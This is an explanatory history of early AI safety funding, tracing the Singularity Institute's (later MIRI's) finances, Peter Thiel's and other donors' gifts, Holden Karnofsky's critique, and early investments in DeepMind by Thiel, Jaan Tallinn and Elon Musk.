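# Early AI safety funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and other tech donors

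## AI risk work before it had large donors, 2000 to 2005

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. One branch deals with systems far more capable than any that existed in 2000, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work that people can do, and the superintelligent machines that might follow it. People in this branch worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Between about 2000 and 2017, their work depended on a few people who had made money in technology, including Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

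Before those donors arrived, AI risk was a subject for a small circle of transhumanists, who talked mostly on email lists. Transhumanists think humanity should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. Some in this circle expected a Singularity, a supposed point at which machines smarter than people start to drive rapid technical progress, and wanted to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI born in 1979, launched a list for them in March 1999. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described members as interested in reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible", and the list excluded general futurist debate in favour of practical projects.

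That September Yudkowsky was already thinking about an organisation, and in an email titled *History of ExI and Foresight?* he asked how two older futurist bodies, the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, had incorporated and where they had found their first funders. On 1 January 2000 he published *The Plan to Singularity*, which he called the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. Much of the plan was out of date within months. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The charity became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

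The Atkinses paid for Yudkowsky's research fellowship. In his 2002 email *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky wrote that they gave him $24,000 a year and rent-free living space on their property. He guessed that a new donor would need $32,000 a year to match both. Later accounts give about $20,000 a year, but the email is better evidence because Yudkowsky wrote it just as the arrangement ended. If the fellowship ran from SIAI's founding until then, the couple spent a little over $50,000 on it in cash.

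The support stopped in November 2002, when Brian Atkins told the institute's followers that personal financial problems left him and his wife unable to continue funding it. He wrote that their view of the institute had not changed and that both would stay on its board. A previous donor covered four more months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on savings. If nobody else provided funding, he planned to take a job and work on the Singularity in his spare time, which he said he would consider a failure.

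### From hastening AI to making it friendly

At first, the Atkinses were funding an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. When another transhumanist asked whether the institute meant to study the Singularity or to practise a belief system, Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted this answer approvingly that September in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*.

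Yudkowsky's hurry rested on an argument about morality, which he later reconstructed in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, one of several essays about his own mistakes. In 1997 he believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people could. To handle the possibility that a superintelligence would feel no pull to do anything in particular, he assumed that life has a meaning and set aside the possibilities in which it has none. Those premises left little reason to wait, or to worry about what goals a machine starts with. He later concluded that he had gone wrong by assuming, without examining it, that "right" meant the same as an argument that would compel every possible mind.

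His change of course began as a side project. In September 2000 he put aside a technical paper on building a superhuman AI to write a short companion piece on "Friendly AI", his term for AI with benevolent goals. When he circulated a draft eight months later, the companion piece was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper, as he reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out a design for a machine's goals and examined whether a mind at or above human level would help or harm people.

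In 2001, though, the institute still treated friendliness as a specification for a machine it intended to build. When it received tax-exempt status that April, it announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a system able to understand and improve itself. The Foresight Institute carried the announcement in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he then regarded Friendly AI as a precaution. He thought that developers who could not tell whether a design would turn out benevolent should choose one for which they could tell. He did not yet know whether a superintelligence could fill the universe with something worthless.

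The idea of an optimisation process convinced Yudkowsky. He meant anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Human intelligence does this, and natural selection does it blindly. His third example, from his own unfinished science-fiction story, was a physical effect that forces a particular result to happen. Such a process need not have good aims, or anything a person would recognise as a wish. Given a different measure of success, it will steer towards a different outcome just as effectively. Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity to no purpose, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

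*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts this realisation in late 2002. Yudkowsky was relying on memory, and he admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A reader commenting on that essay remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. If late 2002 is right, the institute received nearly all of the Atkinses' donations before its researcher fully accepted that what he wanted to build could, by default, kill everyone.

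Later appeals for money still combined promoting the Singularity with making AI safe. Yudkowsky's email of November 2002 listed both "building a Singularity movement" and developing the theory of Friendly AI among the fellowship's achievements. In May 2004 the institute's new executive director, Tyler Emerson, sent out its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004). In it, the institute said that speeding up AI would speed up the Singularity, and that Friendly AI would protect the result. In another passage, it announced that it was recruiting programmers to produce the world's first AGI, with two team members confirmed, and promised to hold off work on any project with a major potential for existential risk until there was proof that the net result would benefit humanity.

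So a donor in 2004 could reasonably believe either that the money would hasten advanced AI or that it would make advanced AI safe. Donors later disagreed about which aim they had funded, and the institute's papers from these years support both readings. Until 2006, its tax filings gave its mission as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. The mission in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and no longer mentions building anything. MIRI now calls for AI development to stop until someone solves the problem of controlling an AI's goals.

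### How the institute raised money

After the Atkinses withdrew, Yudkowsky considered other sources of funding. He expected little from large foundations because, he wrote, their fields of interest were too narrow, their funding cycles were too long, and their committees were afraid of looking foolish. He hoped instead for a small foundation controlled by one or two founders who could decide quickly and answered to nobody, or, most likely, a rich individual. The eventual donors fit this description well.

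For the time being, the institute relied on small gifts. Emerson's bulletin listed the donors for March and April 2004. One man gave $7,000 and another $1,200. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each, and there were two single gifts of $200. If the monthly donors gave in both months, the total was about $9,160, three quarters of it from the man who gave $7,000.

The bulletin also announced a matching challenge to fund what it called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The institute first sought $10,000 in pledges to match donations from the public, which would then have 90 days to give the same amount, for a total of $20,000. One supporter had pledged $2,000. A 2011 copy of Wikipedia's article *Singularity Institute* says that a fellowship challenge in 2004 raised $35,000, though an unsigned encyclopedia entry is weak evidence for the sum.

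Matching makes a small gift look twice as large. Its real size depends on its counterfactual effect, meaning what it changed compared with what would have happened without it. If the matching donor would have given the full amount anyway, each dollar from the small donor adds only one dollar. It is seldom clear from the announcement of a challenge whether this is the case, and the same uncertainty applies to much larger gifts.

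Donors can also restrict a gift so that the charity may spend it only on a stated purpose. An unrestricted gift leaves the choice to the charity, and a donor who later dislikes that choice has little ground for complaint. Yudkowsky both sat on the board and received the fellowship, so the institute adopted a rule that it could pay him only with money that donors had expressly released to the fellowship fund. He noted that the law did not require this. Restrictions remain common in MIRI's finances. Its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) shows net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, of which about $6.3 million carried donor restrictions.

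### What a tax return shows about donors

Much of what outsiders know about these sums comes from Form 990, the yearly return in which a US charity reports its income, spending and pay to the tax authority. Anyone can read the returns. For example, ProPublica's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million. Small charities may file a shorter version, *Form 990-EZ*, which in 2002 was open to organisations with receipts below $100,000 and assets below $250,000.

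The Singularity Institute filed the short-form tax return for 2002, 2003 and 2004, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of every return he could find. Its receipts in each of those years should therefore have been under $100,000. The institute reported a balance of about $32,450 at the end of 2004, roughly what Yudkowsky had wanted for one year of the fellowship. Its returns list Yudkowsky's pay as research grants up to 2005 and as salary from 2006.

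The forms give less complete information about donors. US law does not require a public charity to publish its donors' names, so a reader usually sees only the total contributions. The institute disclosed more than it had to. Its 2009 return gave details of major gifts over several years, but *SIAI—An Examination* still had to rely on a conversation with the institute for the amount of Thiel's 2006 donation. The returns also do not record why donors gave or what they expected in exchange.

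The institute's reported figures need to be read with care. The opening balance on its 2006 return was about $70,000 lower than the previous year's accounts implied, apparently because one part of the earlier form omitted an expense. Yudkowsky's 2009 salary is listed as $95,000, but he explained that this included a month of his 2010 salary, which the payroll company had paid early.

Private foundations must list the grants they pay on a separate tax return, described in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2003). A gift made through a foundation may therefore appear in the donor's records even when it is missing from the recipient's. Personal gifts leave no such public record, so evidence of them has to come from announcements, interviews and sometimes lawsuits.

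### The funders who came later

Effective altruism and the rationalist community, which both shaped the later history, did not yet exist in 2005. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument. It took its name in 2011. Many of its members gave to global health, but a growing number came to think money was better spent on reducing existential risk. The movement overlapped with the rationalist community, the readers and writers who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong from the late 2000s.

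Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made the risks of advanced AI a focus area and became the largest funder of work on them. According to the EA Forum, its grants to MIRI alone totaled over $14.7 million by July 2022.

The table compares the main gifts and funds. Musk's gift was more than four hundred times the annual amount of Yudkowsky's original fellowship. The figures for Thiel's challenge and Open Philanthropy's grants come from *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Donors or recipients announced the figures for Musk, the 2017 fund and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

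| Date | Who gave | Who received | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | $24,000 a year, plus housing |
| March–April 2004 | Nine small donors | Singularity Institute | About $9,160 |
| 2005–2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | Matching gift of up to $100,000 |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area charity | $10 million |
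| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight Foundation and others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | About $760,000 in cryptocurrency |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

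## Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute, 2005 to 2015

Peter Thiel met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005 and began giving to the Singularity Institute that winter. Tax returns and donor lists cannot confirm the dinner, but their dates are consistent with it. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000 from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. That limit was about three times the institute's balance at the end of 2004. Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

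The position may not have involved much advising. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, later recalled that he phoned the advisors after his appointment and most said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He did not name them, so Thiel may have been an exception.

### How much Thiel gave

Accounts of Thiel's support usually put it at about $1.6 million. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 from his private foundation, the Thiel Foundation. MIRI gives no dates for this total, so a yearly account has to draw on other records.

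Those records conflict for 2007. Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, reported a gift of $125,000 in *SIAI*. Live Forever Club's online profile, *Thiel Foundation*, lists Thiel as providing half of a $400,000 matching fund that May, or $200,000. Both figures could be right. A matching pledge sets only a maximum, so the donor pays less if the public gives less, and Thiel could have paid part of the money in a later tax year. Reinhart's figure is the better guide to what the institute received in 2007, because he worked from its tax returns.

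In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's Visiting Fellows programme, and a few others. According to Karnofsky's published notes, Thiel had given the institute $250,000 over the previous year.

| Period | Thiel's gifts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | Match of up to $100,000 | *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* |
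| 2007 | $125,000, or up to $200,000 | *SIAI* for the lower figure, Live Forever Club for the higher |
| Year to February 2011 | $250,000 | Karnofsky's interview notes |
| Other years, including 2008, 2009 and the years after the interview | $1.08 million to $1.15 million | Subtraction from the total |
| All years | $1,627,000 | MIRI's donor list |

Roughly two thirds of the total is therefore undated. It is unlikely to have all arrived in 2008 and 2009, since the institute received about $632,000 from all sources in 2009. Much of Thiel's money probably came after the 2011 interview.

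Exactly when Thiel stopped giving is also unclear. MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation among its past contributors, a heading for donors who gave less than $500 in the previous five years. His support had therefore all but ended by spring 2021. The list is consistent with a last gift around 2015 but does not prove it.

The total of $1,627,000 may be too low. MIRI lists the foundation but not Thiel personally, so it may have left out early gifts that he made in his own name.

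### His share of the institute's income

Murray estimated that the institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the year in which Thiel gave $250,000, which would make his share between 36 and 50 percent. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, then emailed Karnofsky a firmer figure of $631,794 in gross receipts for 2009 and said that 2010 would be higher. If she was right and Thiel's $250,000 arrived in 2010, his share of that year's receipts was below 40 percent.

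One of the institute's fundraisers objected that Murray knew nothing about its plans or finances, and that it was false to present his remarks as an interview with the institute. Karnofsky answered that Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that both Vassar and Willey had sent corrections before publication. The fundraiser then admitted that he had not known this. The figures are only rough, as Karnofsky and the institute had agreed they would be, but two of the institute's senior people had seen them.

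Thiel's share seems to have been similar in 2007. According to *SIAI*, most of that year's donations came from Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Thiel gave 39 percent of their combined $323,000, and a slightly smaller share of the institute's total income. Zahra, who is now far less well known, gave almost as much.

Thiel was probably the largest donor in both years, but he did not provide most of the money. The institute still could not easily have done without his donations. Reinhart had expected many small donors but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue. The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its assets would not have covered a year of spending.

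### The other large donors

The most important other donor was Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. Murray told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found no one, and become a donor. From December 2010 to January 2011, Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched donations to the institute up to $125,000.

| Donor | Total on MIRI's list | Other details |
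|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Co-funded the match of 2010–2011 |
| Loren Merritt | $750,000 | Developer of the x264 video software |
| Edwin Evans | $639,196 | Co-funded the match of 2010–2011; co-founder of Linc Global |
| Richard Schwall | $573,730 | Founder of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens |
| Brian Cartmell | $146,700 | Gave $75,000 of this in 2007 |
| Brandon Reinhart | $50,050 | Reviewed the institute's tax returns in 2011 |
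| Robert Zahra | Not listed | Gave $123,000 in 2007 |

The descriptions of Merritt, Evans and Schwall come from MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*. The totals run to April 2026, and the first four donors have all given something since 2021, so the table overstates what they gave in Thiel's years. Their totals also include any matching funds that their gifts attracted. Zahra is missing because MIRI names only donors who want recognition, so other important donors may be missing too. Most of the institute's larger donors, such as the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, came after Thiel's years.

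Yudkowsky's writing brought in some of this money. He began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction about careful reasoning, in February 2010. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first heard of it through the story.

### What the money paid for

Most of the money paid for people. In early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. These salaries total $226,000, slightly less than Thiel gave that year. No record links his gifts to particular salaries, but without his gifts the institute would have had to find about half its budget elsewhere.

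The Visiting Fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month. It began in 2009 and brought people, many of them LessWrong readers, to the institute to work together for weeks or months. Most received only room and board, but Murray and two researchers also got $1,500 a month. The fellows worked on decision theory and on how to specify a friendly AI's goals. Murray thought the programme had attracted nearly enough donations to cover its cost. The institute's fellows wrote papers in 2009, including one by Carl Shulman on arms control and rapidly self-improving AI.

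Thiel's money probably did not pay for the institute's move from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, although people sometimes attribute the move to it. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the move to 2 February 2005, more than ten months before the first gift it records. The move more likely helped the institute find Thiel.

Some of the institute's work in these years was closer to building AGI than to making it safe. Ben Goertzel, who wanted to create AGI himself, became its director of research in September 2007. In July 2008 the institute helped start OpenCog, a project Goertzel directed on the architecture of a general AI. Google paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. Goertzel worked at the institute until 2010.

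In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, nearly half of what Thiel gave in the year before the interview. The institute pressed criminal charges and recovered part of the money.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. He thought it survived until Muehlhauser arrived only because enough money kept coming in. Yudkowsky was hardly a neutral judge, but his account was unflattering to himself. If he was right, Thiel and the other large donors mainly kept a badly run charity going until someone could fix it.

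When Vassar stepped down from the institute in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company selling personalised medical research to wealthy clients, Thiel put in $500,000. That was twice what he had given the institute in the year before the interview.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. According to *SIAI*, the institute founded it in 2006 in cooperation with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who had popularised the idea of the Singularity. The first Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and lasted one day, while later ones usually lasted two. The institute held the 2009 and 2011 Summits in New York and the other five in the Bay Area. Thiel took part in the 2006 and 2011 Summits, according to Live Forever Club.

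Speakers at the Summit held different views of AI, and the audience heard both warnings about AGI and plans for building it. In 2009, Salamon spoke about shaping an "intelligence explosion", Yudkowsky about how biases affect people's judgement of giant risks, and Goertzel about reaching beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke in 2012.

The institute reported only estimated attendance in its tax returns. The 2010 Summit was reportedly the largest up to that point. Reinhart wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had watched recordings online, a claim that is harder to check.

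At first the Summit was free to attend and relied on donors. The 2007 event cost $101,577, equal to almost a third of that year's three largest gifts combined. In 2008 the institute began charging for tickets and taking sponsorship. By 2010 the Summit was making a surplus, which Murray described as slight, so it was publicizing the institute at no net cost to donors.

Reinhart considered the Summit a particular success because it drew press coverage and helped people in the field meet. Muehlhauser later credited it with attracting the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the Singularity, and Tomer Kagan, who became a board member and donor. At the 2010 Summit, the founders of the AI company DeepMind met Thiel, who became an early investor. In December 2012, the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which teaches about emerging technologies. Some supporters were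 glad that the institute could concentrate on research, while others worried that the new owner would dilute the conference.

### Karnofsky's case against funding the institute

People had been arguing about the value of such work for some time. A commenter on GiveWell's (2010) blog post about the Summit doubted that any proposal for directly reducing existential risk would do more to help humanity survive than everyday good works.

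In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises but said he had seen little evidence that it had the right team. He suggested it prove its ability by building something useful and harmless, such as speech recognition software. The institute's representatives were reluctant because publishing general insights into AGI could help someone build an unsafe AGI. They also said they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a full project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

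Karnofsky's view had hardened by the following year. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. He thought the case for the institute having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

He had three objections to its theory. The first was that even a carefully designed "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its design was safe, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, and that the institute then switched the machine on. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because people make mistakes in complex plans and this one would leave no room to test the theory and correct it.

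Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. He distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows its results to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, ranks possible routes but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought AGI could work in the same way, and people could use such a tool to study the safety of agents. In its publications, the institute mostly assumed that AGI would be an agent.

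Third, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, especially a sudden jump to AGI. If AI improved gradually, better tools might make early theories of friendliness useless. He expected the institute's work to have no effect on the risk of extinction, but if it had one, he thought it would increase the risk.

Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. He found few publications for the size of its staff, no achievements that would impress an outsider, and an unsupported belief that its people were unusually rational. He saw the theft, which came to more than a fifth of the 2009 budget, as a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.

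The institute's supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers. He was not persuaded, because he had found no public statement in which either man endorsed the institute's specific views, and their talks at the Summits made him think they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to believe that faster innovation in general was good, which was hard to reconcile with a warning that AGI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that both men might value the Summit, or ambitious technology in general, more than the theory of friendliness. He was guessing at their motives, but he had looked for an endorsement and said that a clear one would shift his view. Thiel explained his motives only much later, after he had turned against the institute's ideas.

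Some supporters argued that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands money by promising an enormous but very improbable reward. He noted that the institute's leading figures also rejected the argument. For donors committed to reducing existential risk, he recommended a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends where to send it.

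### Muehlhauser's reply

After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a longer reply later that year, he agreed that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them.

He defended its central argument. The institute already believed that a friendly AI would be extremely hard to build, so the first objection mattered only if tools offered a safer route. He doubted that they did, because tools could also go wrong in unexpected ways. Agents would also be more powerful, so people would have strong reasons to build them. Even if the first six teams limited themselves to tools, a seventh might build an agent. Yudkowsky argued in a separate reply that designing a safe tool would require much the same expertise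 as designing a safe agent.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of friendliness, so the world would need security measures to stop such people. Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents, but that does not show that a theory developed in 2012 would make those agents safe.

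Muehlhauser also denied that the institute's case depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He thought it was enough that machines would eventually do most tasks, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that early work could improve the odds of a good outcome. He explained the thin research record by saying that the institute had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for a proper research team, which would take at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. He thought that reforming the institute would require funding but would be easier than starting again.

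The two men still disagreed about how to judge a charity. Muehlhauser compared the institute with the few other organisations working on AI risk, above all the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky thought it should compete with every charity asking for donations. He added that donors needed more evidence of the institute's general competence if it wanted a broader mission.

They stayed in contact after the exchange. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that Muehlhauser and two colleagues were organising workshops, and Muehlhauser added that they were also trying out grant writing. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, which began funding MIRI in 2016.

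## Donors who also invested in AI companies: DeepMind and Vicarious, 2010 to 2014

Around the time Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $250,000 in a year, his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested about nine times as much in DeepMind, a London company that planned to build AGI. Tallinn and Musk later became DeepMind shareholders. Thiel and Musk also backed Vicarious, a California company with a similar aim.

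This combination was less strange then than it may look now. Few people outside the institute's circle took AGI seriously, and some people inside it both feared AGI and wanted to build it. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, had argued in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that a sufficiently capable machine could be extremely dangerous. The Singularity Institute's Canadian sister organisation gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. By 2011 his job was building AGI, and in a LessWrong interview that year he called AI his number one risk for the century.

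The journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Thiel described a different worry in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. For someone with that fear, funding an AGI company and funding the Summit served the same purpose.

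### The pitch to Thiel

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, thought AGI should copy the brain's general methods but not its wiring. They planned the company with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked in charities and local government.

According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. In August 2010 he gave a talk there on a neuroscience approach to building AGI, and his opening slide showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time. Legg already knew people at the institute. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel, according to the Millicosm *Book Review*.

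The conversation was at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about bishops and knights. Players value the two pieces equally, but each can do things the other cannot, and Hassabis said the best players understood those differences. Thiel was interested enough to invite the founders back the next day. Hassabis gave this account to The New York Times, and Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) repeats it.

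Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest within the first meeting. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, says the decision took weeks. Hassabis also said in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and needed persuading that a big technology company could grow in London, which is easier to reconcile with the slower account.

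Yudkowsky's introduction cost the institute nothing and does not appear in its accounts, but it may have been one of the most consequential things the institute did in these years. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for so long that he might have reached Thiel some other way, but the institute provided the event and the person who introduced them.

### How much Founders Fund invested

Published figures for Thiel's investment in DeepMind roughly agree. Business Insider and Hagey both give about $2.25 million. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million. At the average 2010 exchange rate of about $1.55 to the pound, Thiel's share was worth about $2.17 million. Rounding or a different day's exchange rate could explain the difference of less than 4 percent.

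DeepMind's *Unaudited Financial Statements* (2012) support the total, showing a share premium of £1,986,176 at the end of September 2011. The share premium is what shareholders have paid above the face value of their shares, so it is a good guide to how much a young company has raised.

The filings match Hodson's figures less closely for Thiel's portion. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists three Founders Fund vehicles as holding 2,471,998 of the 2,996,998 shares from the first round, known as Series A. That is 82 percent, whereas Hodson's figures imply 70 percent. If everyone paid the same price, about 66 pence a share, Founders Fund spent £1.64 million, or about $2.5 million. It may have bought more shares after its first payment, or paid less per share than the others.

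The shares belonged to funds that Thiel's firm ran largely with other people's money, so most of the later profit belonged to those people. Press accounts often describe the investment as Thiel's own money.

### Testing the 5,000 percent return

Hodson writes that Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million and that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000 percent return. A gain of 5,000 percent means getting back 51 times the original stake. Readers can check the reported return against the filings.

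DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014) lists a total of 16,406,358 shares, so the Founders Fund shares from the first round were about 15 percent of the company. The table applies that percentage to three reported sale prices, including the £400 million (about $660 million at the time) in City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. This calculation assumes that Google paid the same price for every share and that DeepMind never split its shares.

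| Price for the whole company | Source | Value of the first-round shares | Multiple of $2.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Business Insider, which says "more than" | $75 million | 33 |
| $600 million | Hodson | $90 million | 40 |
| $660 million | City AM | $99 million | 44 |
| $762 million | Price needed for a 5,000 percent gain | $115 million | 51 |

At Hodson's own price, the gain was about 3,900 percent. Some of the 16.4 million shares may have been issued after the sale. Companies House, the UK register of companies, records the last share issue on 2 December 2013, which brought the total to about 15.5 million. Using that total raises the gain to about 4,200 percent. If Founders Fund spent $2.5 million, the gain falls to about 3,500 percent. So 5,000 percent looks like an exaggeration.

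Some "early investors" did far less well. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists a price of £3.5237 for one class of preferred shares, more than five times the first-round price. Anyone who paid that price made about six times their money.

Founders Fund's $90 million was roughly 55 times the total MIRI says it received from the Thiel Foundation. Because backing AGI was a good investment as well as a cause, it is hard to infer investors' beliefs about AI risk from their share purchases.

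### Tallinn joins in the second round

Tallinn wrote in an online comment that he did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round. He said his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Some accounts say that he and Thiel funded DeepMind from the start. Tallinn's comment corrected one of these, and its writer then changed the text.

Companies House records are consistent with his account. The registry received notice of his appointment as a director on 27 January 2012, during a series of share issues that lasted from December 2011 to March 2012. A board seat is a lot of access for a 1 percent stake. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had co-founded PayPal with Thiel, also sat on the board.

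At Google's price, Tallinn's 1 percent was worth about $6 million, more than three times the total that MIRI lists for him up to 2026. He kept giving to AI safety after the sale and may have used some of the proceeds, but the records do not show whether he did.

### Musk and the conversation about Mars

Musk met Hassabis in 2012 at a conference that Thiel's Founders Fund organised, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Later, at the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles, Musk told Hassabis that he was building rockets to reach Mars because a colony there could preserve humanity if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis said that AI was another danger. In Isaacson's telling, Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

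In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, Musk and Hassabis were comparing the importance of their work when Musk raised the danger, saying that people would need a refuge on Mars if AI turned against them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. The two accounts differ on who first mentioned the risk, and both date from long after Musk had become famous for warning about AI. In both, Hassabis made the case to Musk for taking AI seriously, and Musk then invested in DeepMind.

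The evidence for Musk's motive is a little better. In a CNBC interview in June 2014, he said he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could turn out to be dangerous, rather than to make money. The interview came about two years after his conversation with Hassabis and a few months after he had failed to stop Google buying DeepMind, so it is not a record of what he thought when he invested. But it predates his gift to the Future of Life Institute and the founding of OpenAI.

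Musk's holding was probably small. City AM listed a trust led by him among several small investors, along with Tallinn and the app developer Nick D'Aloisio. But it also included Founders Fund in that group, which was wrong if "small" meant a percent or two.

### The sale to Google

Thiel was losing interest by then. According to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, he had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because almost nobody else did, and by late 2012 he had given up on investing more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre to call DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

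Mallaby reports that Musk boasted about his DeepMind investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and the LessWrong *Book review* suggests this may have helped prompt Google's purchase. Mark Zuckerberg also wanted DeepMind for Facebook. Another review of Mallaby, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), describes a bidding war between Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders.

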